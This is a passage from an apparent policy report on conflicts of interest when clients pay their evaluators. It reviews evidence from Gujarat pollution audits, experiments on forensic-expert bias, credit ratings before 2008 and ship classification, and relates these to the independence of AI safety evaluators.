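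Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator's enforcement pattern probably explains this. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the factory or ordered its power cut off in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% when pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit. A factory slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report and little reason to clean up.

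About 30% of factories under each system filed no report in a typical year, and the dirtiest may have been the most likely not to file. The researchers therefore measured emissions at factories whether or not they had filed. They also tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300, though the benefit figure depends on rough assumptions about the harm pollution does.

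### Four changes at once

The researchers introduced assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Testing every combination of the four parts would have required 16 groups of about 30 factories each, too few for a reliable answer.

Each part of the reform affects a different term in the leniency condition from the previous section, F + hC > qV. Assignment reduces h, the chance that an honest report drives the client away, to zero, because the factory can't dismiss its auditor. Central payment removes any official fee that depends on a good report, although a factory could still offer a bribe (F). Back-checks raise q, the chance of exposure. Higher fees could raise V, the future income at stake, but probably not by much here, because the average auditor received 21,000 rupees more per audit than under the old system and had to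 spend about 26,000 more to do the work properly.

Each part also depends on the others. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win an auditor business, even with occasional back-checks. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the numbers. If the fee didn't cover the samples, even an auditor that wanted to be accurate would have trouble doing so.

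The bonuses for accuracy began at the start of the second year. Reported pollution at factories under the new system had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. It didn't jump at factories under the old system. This suggests that the bonuses made reports more accurate, but the researchers didn't assign the bonuses at random, so something else that changed that winter might explain part of the jump.

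The evidence for back-checks is weaker. When the colleges began repeating readings at factories under the old system, auditors whose readings had recently been repeated became more accurate at other factories under that system, apparently because they realised that someone might check their work there too. None of this evidence isolates the effect of assigning auditors, the part that most directly removes the client's power over the evaluator. Proposals to assign evaluators to AI developers and pool the fees can cite Gujarat as evidence for the combination only if they also include someone to repeat the evaluators' work.

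### What the state kept

The regulator's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012. A court had created the audit scheme, so a court had to approve the changes, and the new rules did not take effect until January 2015. Software now matches auditors with factories at random, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff can influence the choice. A notice reproduced in Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020) shows that the regulator was still assigning auditors this way five years later.

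The state didn't carry out the back-checks. J-PAL's announcement of the reform, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, said that auditors' work would be double-checked. But 3ie found in 2019 that officials were still only reading the reports, and nobody was returning to the factories to repeat the measurements. No official would give a reason. 3ie suggests that the regulator may have lacked money or staff, or that existing auditors may have opposed the checks.

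In 2022 India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, published a review of air pollution control in Gujarat. Part of one chapter, *Other important issues*, covers the audit scheme's reports on 26 industrial sites for 2017–18 and 2018–19, after random assignment had begun. The auditors' air readings didn't match those from the regulator's inspections and from automatic monitors. Only six of the 26 reports estimated the total amount of pollution released, and five of those estimates were wrong. The regulator hadn't raised the missing figures with the auditors, and the public couldn't see the reports.

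The review doesn't report how large the mismatches were or whether they favoured the factories, so it can't show that auditors had gone back to pleasing clients. They may have been careless, and assigning auditors to factories does little to prevent that. The regulator also had too few staff to check the auditors. CAG reports that the state abolished 223 of the regulator's posts in 2018, although the number of factories it oversaw had more than tripled in about a decade.

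Regulators in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied the Gujarat model but didn't adopt it. Neither state had an existing body of outside auditors or a court order requiring them. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules for environmental audits. Rule 13 requires auditors to be assigned at random, but another rule lists audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company being audited, among an auditor's tasks. The rules leave fee levels and payment methods to later guidelines.

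### Experts who believed they worked for one side

A Gujarat auditor who wrote down a reading without taking a sample knew the reading was false. But many evaluators have to make judgements, and they may favour the client without noticing. Psychologists have studied this in experts who testify in court, because opposing sides often hire experts to assess the same person.

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess sex offenders from their case files. The experts were led to believe that they were consulting on a real legal case, and only four guessed that it was invented. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, a magazine account with interviews, describes the deception. The experts attended a free training course on two scoring tools, and about three weeks later they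 met a lawyer for 15 minutes. He told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defence, and gave each a short talk to suit that side. All the experts then scored the same three main files for the same pay.

Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave the offenders higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. On the Psychopathy Checklist, a 40-point scale on which experts judge traits such as lack of remorse, the average gap was about three points. The largest effect in the study was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average prosecution expert in that comparison scored the offender higher than about 80% of defence experts.

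The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a trial might. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution expert's checklist score was more than six points higher. Ordinary scoring error should produce a gap that large in that direction less than 3% of the time. The other tool, the Static-99, relies more on facts such as age and past convictions, and the expert's side affected its scores less. Tighter scoring rules therefore seem to reduce the bias, though they didn't remove it.

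The researchers later sent the participants their scores, but most still thought the problem lay with other people. "Nobody thinks they're the hired gun, right?" Murrie told Pacific Standard. Public employees suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones.

Because everyone received the same pay, the experiment doesn't show how much of the bias came from money. The lawyer's talk, which told the experts what one side hoped to find, may have mattered as much. An evaluator that takes no fee but gets all its briefings from the client might be influenced in the same way.

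In real cases, experts and lawyers also choose each other. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in US jurisdictions with the death penalty. Of these, 68% said they would accept death penalty cases from the prosecution, the defence or the court. Another 9% would work for the defence, or for the defence and the court, but not for the prosecution. This group opposed the death penalty more strongly than the rest. Nobody would work only for the prosecution. These are survey answers, but they suggest that the experts available to each side may differ before lawyers choose among them. Murrie and colleagues' random assignment removed such differences, so their result probably understates the total gap between opposing experts in real trials.

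### Failed replications

Later experiments have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, describe two in which participants read a letter from the lawyer who had supposedly hired them, then judged how believable a witness was. Sauerland and colleagues found that the letters biased the judgements, but Arbiyah and colleagues found no such effect using the same letters and materials.

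Otzipka and Volbert then ran their own test online with 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany. Each read a letter from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court, and then the same ambiguous file on an alleged case of child sexual abuse. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants working for the alleged victim's lawyer rated the allegation's credibility at about 27 on average, compared with 20 for those working for the defence. The difference was in the expected direction but not quite statistically significant.

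The side did affect which evidence participants called most important. On a scale from −1 (all evidence favouring the defence) to +1 (all favouring the alleged victim), the defence's experts scored 0.19 lower than the victim's. The difference was barely statistically significant, but it suggests that a client could influence which evidence a report presents as important without changing its headline score.

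These failures don't refute the 2013 result. Murrie and colleagues studied practising experts who met a lawyer and thought their scores would affect real people. The German participants, more than half of them students, received €5 or €7 for about half an hour's work on a case they knew was an exercise. The German researchers also recruited fewer than the 206 participants they wanted, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. But the mixed results make it unsafe to assume that every evaluator will favour its client by 0.85 standard deviations, the largest effect in a single study.

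A more careful procedure didn't help much either. Half of the German participants had to list the evidence in a grid and mark whether each item fitted three competing explanations, a method devised for intelligence analysts. Their ratings and choice of evidence weren't significantly more balanced than those of the other half. Sauerland and colleagues had also found that the bias remained when they told people to consider evidence for and against the witness.

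### Rewards for accuracy

In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman describe experiments on whether money could correct biased judgement. People given the same information about a company estimated its value. Some advised its buyer, who wanted a low figure, and others its seller, who wanted a high one. After giving their client a valuation, they privately estimated what impartial experts would say the company was worth, and they earned more if this estimate was accurate.

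The private estimates still favoured the client. In a 2002 *Harvard Business Review* article, an early account of the research, Bazerman and two colleagues reported that the sellers' advisers gave estimates averaging about 30% higher than the buyers' advisers did. The participants were students, and the reward for accuracy was small compared with an audit fee. But they seem to have come to believe their own valuations, because anyone exaggerating only to please the client should have stopped once accuracy paid better.

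The same article reports a test in which 139 professional auditors from a large accounting firm judged five ambiguous accounting cases. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company were about 30% more likely to approve its accounts, even though no real client was involved.

In Gujarat, by contrast, reports seem to have improved when auditors began to earn bonuses for accuracy. This may be because an auditor who has been making up soot readings can become accurate by taking samples, and a college can repeat the measurements, whereas an adviser who sincerely overvalues a company doesn't know which way to correct the estimate. Bonuses and penalties should therefore work better for measurements that someone else can repeat than for judgements about ambiguous evidence.

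### Letting investors choose the auditor

For *Does Investor Selection of Auditors Enhance Auditor Independence?* (2004), Brian Mayhew and Joel Pike set up small laboratory markets in which people played managers, auditors and investors for cash. Managers had something to sell, and investors relied on the auditor's report to judge its value. Auditors were paid in all the markets, but managers hired and fired them in some and investors did in others.

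Auditors issued significantly fewer reports that violated their independence when investors chose them, and the markets as a whole produced larger gains. The auditors still worked for a fee and wanted to be rehired, but now they had to please investors, who would lose money if the report was wrong. This supports the models' prediction that an evaluator's behaviour depends on who can dismiss it, even if every evaluator competes for work.

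Investors can choose a good auditor more easily in a laboratory than in a real market. A handful of participants can quickly see which auditor misled them and hire another. A large company may have thousands of shareholders, each with too little at stake to investigate its auditor, and its managers can influence the choice by recommending a firm. The public that relies on a safety evaluation is even more scattered, and may not learn for years that a report was wrong.

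### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure seems a simpler remedy. The client still chooses and pays the evaluator, but readers learn about the payment and can allow for it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). University students guessed the value of the coins in several jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other students, who could examine the jars more closely, advised them.

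The people guessing each jar's value always earned more for an accurate guess. Some of their advisers did too, while others earned more when the guess was high. Some of the guessers whose advisers gained from high guesses learned how those advisers were paid. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested an average of about $16.50 per jar. Those paid for high guesses suggested an average of about $20 when the guesser didn't know how they were paid and about $24 when the guesser did.

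The people guessing discounted the advice more when they knew about the conflict, but not enough to make up for the advisers' extra exaggeration. Their guesses were less accurate and they earned less than if they hadn't known about the conflict, while the advisers did better.

Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerated more when they disclosed their conflict of interest. An adviser who expects a listener to discount the advice may inflate it to compensate. Disclosure may also ease the adviser's conscience, since the listener has been warned. Listeners find it hard to ignore a number they have heard, and they have no way to work out how far to discount it. A report that says the developer paid for the evaluation would leave its readers with the same problem.

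In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same three researchers found a similar pattern with advice about house prices. But disclosure can help if advisers can avoid the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept an arrangement that rewarded biased advice. More advisers turned it down when they would have to disclose it, and the advice improved.

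An evaluator that depends on developers for most of its work can't easily turn all of them down, which limits what disclosure rules could achieve by encouraging evaluators to refuse work. Disclosure may also help more with safety reports than with coin jars. The students had only a number and a warning, while a specialist reading a safety report can check a published method and perhaps repeat the test, and knowing about a payment may tell that reader where to look.

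### Short experiments and small clients

None of these experiments lasted long enough to test whether an evaluator with decades of future income would protect its reputation. The laboratory participants had no professional reputation at stake. Gujarat's auditors did, but they knew the new terms might end after two years, so they had less reason to behave well to keep those terms. Duflo and colleagues also warn that auditors might eventually collude with the people who recheck their work. In separate work on the same market, they found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even under the old system, but the premium was evidently too small to keep most reports honest.

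The clients in Gujarat were also small. Each factory had less than 100 million rupees (about $2 million) of capital, and an audit team could take on up to 15 of them. Losing one would hurt, but few firms relied on a single factory as heavily as Osier, the imaginary evaluator, relies on Larkfield, which provides 40% of its income. The experiment shows that auditors catered even to clients they could do without. The models predict more catering when an evaluator can't do without a client, but no experimenter can create a client that large and observe an evaluator's dependence on it for ten years. Before 2008, rating agencies in the bond market had such clients in the few banks that brought them a steady supply of mortgage products.

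## Statistical studies of credit ratings before 2008

Between 1999 and 2011, Bank of America alone brought securities worth $157 billion to the rating agency S&P to be rated. Nobody assigned such clients to agencies at random, so economists have had to use comparisons that partly substitute for random assignment. They have compared two agencies' ratings of the same bond, one agency's treatment of large and small clients, and an agency's ratings with the output of its own computer model.

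### How a mortgage-backed security got its rating

To make a mortgage-backed security, a bank puts thousands of home loans into a pool and sells claims on the borrowers' payments. It usually divides the claims into layers called tranches. Suppose a $100 million pool has a top tranche of $80 million, a middle one of $15 million and a bottom one of $5 million. When borrowers default, the bottom tranche bears the first $5 million of losses and the middle tranche the next $15 million. Investors in the top tranche lose nothing until losses pass $20 million, so a rating agency can give that tranche its best grade, AAA, even if many of the loans are risky. Investors accept the least interest on AAA securities, so the bank wants the AAA tranche to be as large as possible.

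The agency estimates how many loans will default, how much the lender will recover from them, and how strongly the defaults are linked. It then calculates a loss that the pool should almost never exceed. Securities that lose money only if the pool's losses exceed that level can be rated AAA.

Analysts use judgement in choosing the assumptions behind a rating. Suppose that each loan has a 5% chance of default, that the lender recovers half of a defaulted loan, and that the agency will accept one chance in a thousand of losses reaching the AAA tranche. If the borrowers' fortunes are weakly linked, with a correlation of 0.05 in the standard formula for a large pool, about 16% of the loans default in the one-in-a-thousand case. The pool loses 8%, so 92% of the deal can be rated AAA. With a correlation of 0.20, about 38% default, the pool loses 19%, and only 81% can be rated AAA. The average loss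 is 2.5% with either correlation. US house prices had not fallen sharply across the whole country since the 1930s, so analysts had little data to help them choose between the two correlations.

Banks also made collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which apply the same layering to a pool of bonds or other debts. The pool often contained lower tranches of mortgage securities, so the buyer of a CDO could be two steps removed from the home loans.

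*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) describes how a CDO was rated. The bank's designers had free access to the agencies' rating software, so they often knew the probable result before they asked for a rating. The bank then sent an outline of the deal to a business manager at one or more agencies, who passed it to the analysts. The bank and the agency might go back and forth over the assumptions. If they couldn't agree, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and go to another agency, and the first agency would lose the larger fee for issuing the rating. The sales documents typically made particular ratings a condition of the sale, so a deal that missed its target ratings had to be changed or abandoned.

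### S&P starts charging issuers

Moody's began charging the issuers of corporate bonds in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974. In the four years between, the two agencies often rated the same bond, but the issuer paid Moody's while subscribers paid S&P. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of bonds issued from 1971 to 1978.

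Before S&P switched, Moody's gave the same bonds higher grades than S&P did. After the switch, S&P's grades rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. Comparing the two agencies removes the effect of changes that affected both. If companies had become safer, for example, Moody's grades should have risen too.

S&P's grades rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average. That lowered an issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving it about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. The rise occurred only among bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better grade. A general change in S&P's methods would not obviously have raised the grades of only those bonds.

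But higher grades are not necessarily wrong. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same period and finds that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting default, compared with agencies that investors still paid. This suggests that S&P had been too strict while subscribers paid it. An issuer that hires an agency may show it confidential plans and accounts, and some companies turn out to be safer than they looked from outside. The issuers that pay the highest fees may also have the most private information to share. The 1974 switch is therefore good evidence that grades rise when the issuer starts paying, but weaker evidence that they become too high.

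### Smaller cushions for large clients

By the 2000s all the main agencies charged issuers, so researchers could no longer compare one method of payment with the other in the same way. They could still ask whether clients who brought an agency more business got better ratings from it.

*Structured debt ratings* (Efing and Hau, 2015) covers 672 deals, mostly European, from 1999 to 2011. Efing and Hau converted each tranche's grade into the extra interest that investors usually demanded for that grade, then averaged this across the deal. For every deal, they measured how much business the issuer gave each agency in the surrounding 12 months. Bank of America, for example, gave S&P 76% more business than it gave Fitch over the whole period. They could therefore compare the grades that one bank got from different agencies, which removes any effect of that bank's general skill or reputation. They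 also allowed for late payments on the loans, cash reserves, insurance and other signs of risk.

Agencies gave better ratings to issuers who brought them more business. Efing and Hau estimate that an increase of one standard deviation, or about four times as much business, was associated with a 41% improvement in ratings. They treat a change in logarithms as a percentage, and an exact conversion gives about 34%. For an average deal, that improvement lowers the interest rate implied by the ratings by 0.03 or 0.04 percentage points.

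The advantage is easier to see in the share of each deal that an agency did not rate AAA. This share protects AAA investors from losses, and all three agencies accepted a smaller one from their largest clients, even though those clients' loans had more late payments.

| | Moody's | S&P | Fitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of deal below AAA, all clients | 33% | 35% | 24% |
| Same, largest 10% of clients | 26% | 28% | 20% |
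| Same, largest 5% of clients | 25% | 27% | 17% |
| Loans at least 90 days late, all clients | 1.2% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Same, largest 10% of clients | 1.4% | 1.9% | 1.9% |

The link between business and ratings was stronger for deals with many tranches. It was also about 2.7 times as strong in the boom of 2004 to 2006 as in years outside the boom and the crisis, which fits Bolton and colleagues' model.

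Efing and Hau interpret these differences as favours, but cause and effect could also run the other way. A bank might find that one agency's method happened to give its kind of loan higher ratings, and so send that agency more deals. This practice, known as shopping, would produce much the same statistics even if no analyst had relaxed a standard to please a client, and the ratings would still be too favourable.

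Investors seem to have doubted some of the ratings given to large issuers' securities. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2012) found that during the boom investors demanded higher interest on mortgage securities from large issuers than on similar ones from small issuers. The large issuers' securities later lost more of their value. A careful investor could ask for more interest when a large bank's AAA looked doubtful, but a regulation that treats all AAA securities alike doesn't allow for such doubts. Efing and Hau cite a count showing that at least 44 rules of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) referred to ratings in June 2008.

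### Departures from the agency's own model

An analyst who wants to please a client can override the model's result or choose more favorable inputs. Griffin and Tang looked for both practices in one of the three big agencies' records of 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007. They had both the share of each deal that the agency's model would have allowed to be rated AAA and the share that actually was.

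The agency's model was fairly ordinary. Griffin and Tang built a simple simulation, and its results correlated at 0.82 with the agency's. But the AAA share from the agency's model correlated at only 0.49 with the share in the final rating. The agency had changed the model's figure before issuing the rating, upwards in 84% of cases, and on average the changes added 12.1% of the deal to the AAA tranche.

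The agency increased the AAA share most for the deals that did worst in the model. In the lowest fifth of deals, 42.6% of the deal could be rated AAA under the model, and the agency raised that to 69.4%. In the highest fifth, the figure under the model was 85.3%, and the agency added almost nothing. As a result, CDOs with very different contents came to market with AAA tranches of fairly similar size.

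Analysts can have good reasons to overrule a model. For example, they may know that a manager is unusually skilled or that insurance will cover some of the losses. Griffin and Tang checked for these and similar reasons and found that they didn't explain the changes. If the analysts had been using sound information that the model lacked, deals with large upward changes should have held up about as well as others with the same grade. Instead, the larger the change, the more severe the later downgrades. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012), the published version of the study, repeats this result and adds that the changes grew over time.

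The 2009 draft also reports that only 1.4% of the AAA CDOs that closed between January 1997 and March 2007 met the agency's stated limit on the chance of default for AAA. More than 90% met only the looser limit for AA, the next grade down. Most new deals started to meet the AAA limit exactly around April 2007, just before the large losses began. Relaxing the limit mattered less than the changes to the model's results, because it enlarged the average AAA tranche by only 2.7% of the deal. Griffin and Tang estimate that, with both corrected, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average, near the bottom of the range that cautious investors may buy. They put the difference in value at about $86 billion for the 916 deals.

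These findings don't directly show why the agency made the changes, because it charged the issuer for every deal in the sample, leaving no ratings without the conflict for comparison. Two other comparisons provide indirect evidence. Efing and Hau report that a separate study by Griffin and Tang found that the S&P division that set first ratings applied looser standards than the division that later monitored the same kinds of securities. The first division decided whether the client got its deal, while the monitoring division worked on deals that had already closed. Efing and Hau also report that agencies departed further from their models when they faced more pressure from competitors.

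In *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) used defaults to test whether banks shopped for the agency with the most favorable rating or agencies catered to banks by relaxing their standards to match each other. If banks were shopping, tranches with only one AAA rating should have been riskier, because another agency may have refused to match it. But tranches rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often. Shopping can't easily explain that result, while catering can. Investors in this market were therefore wrong to find a second AAA rating reassuring.

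### When a third agency grew

For most of the 20th century, Moody's and S&P dominated the rating of American corporate bonds. Fitch was as old but much smaller until new managers refinanced it in 1989 and it began buying competitors. In the median industry, it issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third in 2007. Its ratings also began to count in a leading bond index. Until July 2005, the index used the lower of the Moody's and S&P ratings to decide whether a bond was investment grade (BBB or better) or junk. It then switched to the middle of the three agencies' ratings, so a favourable rating from Fitch could make a bond investment grade when the other two disagreed.

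Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared industries in which Fitch's market share grew by different amounts. Its average share rose from 17% in the late 1990s to 42% in the early 2000s in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in most of transport. Where Fitch gained more, Moody's and S&P gave higher grades, and their grades were less closely related to the interest a bond would pay. S&P's grades also became worse at predicting default. Companies rated as junk were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those rated investment grade when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when its share was high.

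Becker and Milbourn tested whether Fitch had expanded in industries that were improving anyway, or in ones where defaults were hard to predict. They found no link between its growth and an industry's profits or borrowing. Financial ratios from company accounts predicted default no worse where Fitch was strong, so those industries were not unusually hard to assess. The bonds Fitch rated tended to have lower grades from the other two agencies, so it was not simply picking the safest ones. Finally, because Fitch grew faster where it had started small, Becker and Milbourn could predict its growth from its 1995 share alone, and later events in an industry could not have affected that prediction.

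These corporate issuers rarely dropped the older agencies. Moody's and S&P rated more than 99.95% of the corporate bonds that Fitch rated. Becker and Milbourn suggest instead that a new competitor reduced the older agencies' expected future earnings, and so the value of protecting their reputations.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the same market and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings once they allowed for unobserved differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn had already allowed for permanent differences, but an industry can also change over time in ways that both attract Fitch and improve the ratings of companies in that industry. The reanalysis casts doubt on the finding that ratings rose with Fitch's share. It does less to explain why the ratio of the default rate among junk companies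 to that among investment-grade companies fell from 7.7 to 2.2.

Studies of other markets are inconclusive. Hung, Kraft and colleagues (2022), in *How Rating Agencies' Market Power Affects Credit Rating Standards*, used data from many countries and concluded that global agencies with more market power set tighter standards. They warn that dominant agencies may also raise more false alarms. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* covers government ratings from 2000 to 2016. Those ratings rose after Fitch gained market share but fell after DBRS, a smaller Canadian agency, gained share.

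A.M. Best had long been almost the only agency grading American insurance companies when S&P entered the market in the late 1980s. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012), in *Information effect of entry into credit ratings market*, found that S&P required insurers to be financially stronger than Best did for an equivalent grade. Among insurers with the same grade from Best, those that sought a second rating from S&P were stronger than average.

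An insurer near the top of its rating grade looked the same to customers as one near the bottom. Only a demanding second rating could show that it was stronger, so S&P could win its business by being strict. A bank selling mortgage securities wanted the largest possible AAA tranche, so agencies competed for its business by allowing a large one. In these examples, the number of evaluators matters less than whether clients could benefit from a difficult test.

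### What the agencies' emails add

Statistics can show that an agency gave large clients better ratings, but not whether its staff meant to. In 2011, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* after a two-year inquiry in which it obtained the agencies' internal messages.

In May 2004 an S&P employee told colleagues that the firm had lost a large mortgage deal to Moody's because S&P required a much larger cushion against losses. In August another employee wrote about a meeting to discuss changing the criteria for CDOs "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals". A UBS banker warned S&P that ratings harsher than Moody's would kill S&P's business in home-loan securities.

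The US Justice Department later sued S&P, and its complaint describes a July 2004 memo on how the firm set its rating criteria. Under the memo, as quoted by Efing and Hau, the managers responsible for "the commercial relationship with clients" had a role in discussing the criteria. An evaluator can shield its analysts from fee negotiations and still let commercial staff influence the rules the analysts apply.

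Some of the pressure seems to have affected analysts without anyone deciding to mislead. In October 2007, Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, wrote in a confidential memo to his board that bankers and issuers continually "pitched" his analysts. He said their views sometimes improved the analysts' judgement and sometimes made it worse, and admitted that "we 'drink the kool-aid'". Griffin and Tang quote a more cynical message from the SEC's examination, in which an analyst worried that her firm's model missed half of a deal's risk, then added that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

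These messages establish something regression results can't, which is that employees knew about the commercial cost of strictness and discussed it when they set criteria. But they are a poor guide to how often this happened. Griffin and Tang point out that the SEC went through more than two million emails and that the evidence of misconduct was mainly a few embarrassing ones. S&P's president, Deven Sharma, told Congress in October 2008 that the SEC had found no evidence that the firm compromised its standards to please issuers. Investigators pick the most damaging messages, and an email about a proposed change doesn't show that the agency made it. The case is stronger when the emails and deal records are considered together, because the emails show staff discussing looser criteria to keep deals and the records show that an agency repeatedly went beyond its own model.

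### Bad models, bad data and falling house prices

According to the Senate report, agencies eventually downgraded to junk more than 90% of the AAA-rated securities issued in 2006 and 2007 that were backed by subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit records. A downgrade is a change in an agency's opinion, and a downgraded security may still repay most of what it owes. Even so, the original ratings were badly wrong, though honest evaluators could have made some of the same mistakes.

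The models depended heavily on inputs that nobody knew well. In the earlier example, raising one correlation from 0.05 to 0.20 more than doubled the cushion that an AAA tranche needed. *The Story of the CDO Market Meltdown* (2009), a Harvard College paper on 735 CDOs, attributes much of the agencies' failure to their reliance on models with imprecise inputs, and the losses themselves mainly to poor home loans made in 2006 and 2007.

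Information about those loans had also become less reliable. Griffin and Tang cite research on careless lending and on fraud by borrowers and brokers, either of which would make a pool look safer than it was. An agency that trusted the bank's loan files would have overrated the pool no matter who paid its fee. But an agency with better incentives might have checked more files, so the explanations based on bad data and on incentives overlap.

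Sharma blamed an event that "virtually no one" had foreseen. Many investors did risk their own money on these securities, and they earned no fees from the ratings. If house prices had kept rising, no one would have discovered many of the inflated ratings.

A nationwide fall in house prices can explain why mortgage securities failed together, but it doesn't explain the differences between them. It can't explain why large clients' deals had thinner cushions against losses, even though those clients' loans were already performing slightly worse nine months after the sale. It also has nothing to do with the rise in S&P's corporate grades in 1974. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's final ratings were less accurate than its model's output, so a bad model only partly excuses those ratings.

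The deals with the largest upward changes were also the ones the model had judged riskiest, so they might have suffered most in a crash anyway. But the agency had removed the extra protection that its model required against that risk. The conflict of interest probably made a serious forecasting error worse, and it gave agencies little reason to look for the error while the fees were coming in. None of these studies can show how much of the total loss an agency without the conflict would have prevented.

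### The case for letting issuers pay

Defenders of issuer-pays argue that an agency depends on investors' trust. As *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* summarises the argument, no single fee could be important enough to risk that trust. Becker and Milbourn quote McDaniel as saying of Moody's that "we are in a business where reputational capital is more important". The firm had a lot to lose, since its revenue grew from $457 million in 1997 to nearly $2.3 billion in 2007. But much of that income came from complex securities, and in Mathis and colleagues' model, reputation fails to keep an agency honest when much of its income comes from that source.

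The ratings also kept much of their value to investors as a ranking of companies by default risk. Even where competition was strongest in Becker and Milbourn's data, companies with junk ratings were more than twice as likely to default as those rated investment grade.

Many users need more than a ranking, though. A pension fund that may buy only investment-grade bonds needs that label to mean the same level of risk from year to year and across kinds of bond. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* describes a study of Moody's ratings from 1980 to 2010 that found large differences in default rates between kinds of bond with comparable grades. From 2000 to 2008, mortgage securities and similar products were Moody's largest source of revenue, and they defaulted unusually often for their grades. Moody's could therefore rank companies sensibly and still rate these products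 far too generously as a class.

The issuer-pays model also makes ratings free to everyone. An agency funded by subscriptions has to withhold its ratings from people who haven't paid, which leaves small investors with less information.

Investors who pay for ratings also have an interest in the result. A fund that already owns a bond may not want a downgrade that would force it to sell. A fund about to buy one would like a low grade and a low price. A bank whose capital requirement depends on ratings may welcome a generous grade on a risky bond, because it can earn more interest while holding less capital, and it would still have that incentive if it paid for the rating itself.

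Comparisons of accuracy do not clearly favour either issuer-paid or subscriber-paid agencies. The 2014 study of the 1970s favours issuer-paid agencies. Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013), as summarised by Efing and Hau, found that Rapid Ratings, which subscribers pay, was more accurate than Moody's and gave earlier warning. But Rapid Ratings sold opinions to people who wanted early warnings, while a downgrade by Moody's could force funds to sell. If regulators gave a subscriber-paid agency's ratings the same legal force, its largest subscribers would have more reason to press it for favourable ones.

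## Inspection records of ships and cars

Errors in a bond rating usually become clear only when the borrower gets into trouble, which may take years, but a second inspector can check a ship or a car within days of the first. Shipping also has a much longer record than mortgage securities, because shipowners have been paying since the 1830s for the certificates that insurers rely on.

### How shipowners came to pay

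In 18th-century London, the merchants who insured ships met at Edward Lloyd's coffee house. They could rarely inspect a ship themselves, and its owner had good reason to overstate its condition. In 1760 a group of these insurers formed a society to employ surveyors, and a few years later it printed a register. The surveyors graded each hull with a vowel, from A for the best to U for the worst, and its equipment as good, middling or bad. Subscribers paid for the book and kept it to themselves, much as investors later did with bond ratings.

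Shipowners had no say in the grades that the underwriters' society gave their ships, even though the grades affected what they paid for insurance. In the late 1790s the society began to grade ships largely by their age and where they were built, which favoured yards on the Thames. Owners responded in 1799 by publishing their own register, known as the Red Book, to rival the underwriters' Green Book. Neither register made enough money, and they merged in 1834 as Lloyd's Register of British and Foreign Shipping, with merchants, owners and underwriters on its committee. The new society charged owners for surveys, a practice that became normal in the industry.

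Charging the owner had practical advantages. Several underwriters might share the risk of one voyage, and each would have preferred that another pay for the survey. The owner also controls when the ship is in dock with its tanks empty, which is when a surveyor can see most. Insurers helped start other societies too. Bureau Veritas began in Antwerp in 1828 to inform underwriters about ships, and Norwegian insurance clubs founded what is now DNV in 1864. Insurers kept using the certificates after owners began paying for the surveys.

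### One surveyor with two jobs

In its private job, a classification society approves a ship's design, watches the yard build it and then "classes" it. Surveyors return every year, and every five years they do a much more thorough special survey, measuring how much of the steel has corroded away. If a surveyor finds a fault, the society usually lets the ship keep its class on condition that the owner repairs it by a certain date.

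The public job comes from international conventions, which make the country where a ship is registered, its flag state, responsible for checking its safety equipment and pollution controls. Few flag states have surveyors in every large port, so most authorise societies to inspect ships and issue certificates on their behalf. AVF's *Le contrôle des navires* (2023), a French presentation on ship inspection, describes one society that acts for more than 130 flag authorities. The owner normally picks a society from the flag state's approved list and pays it for both jobs.

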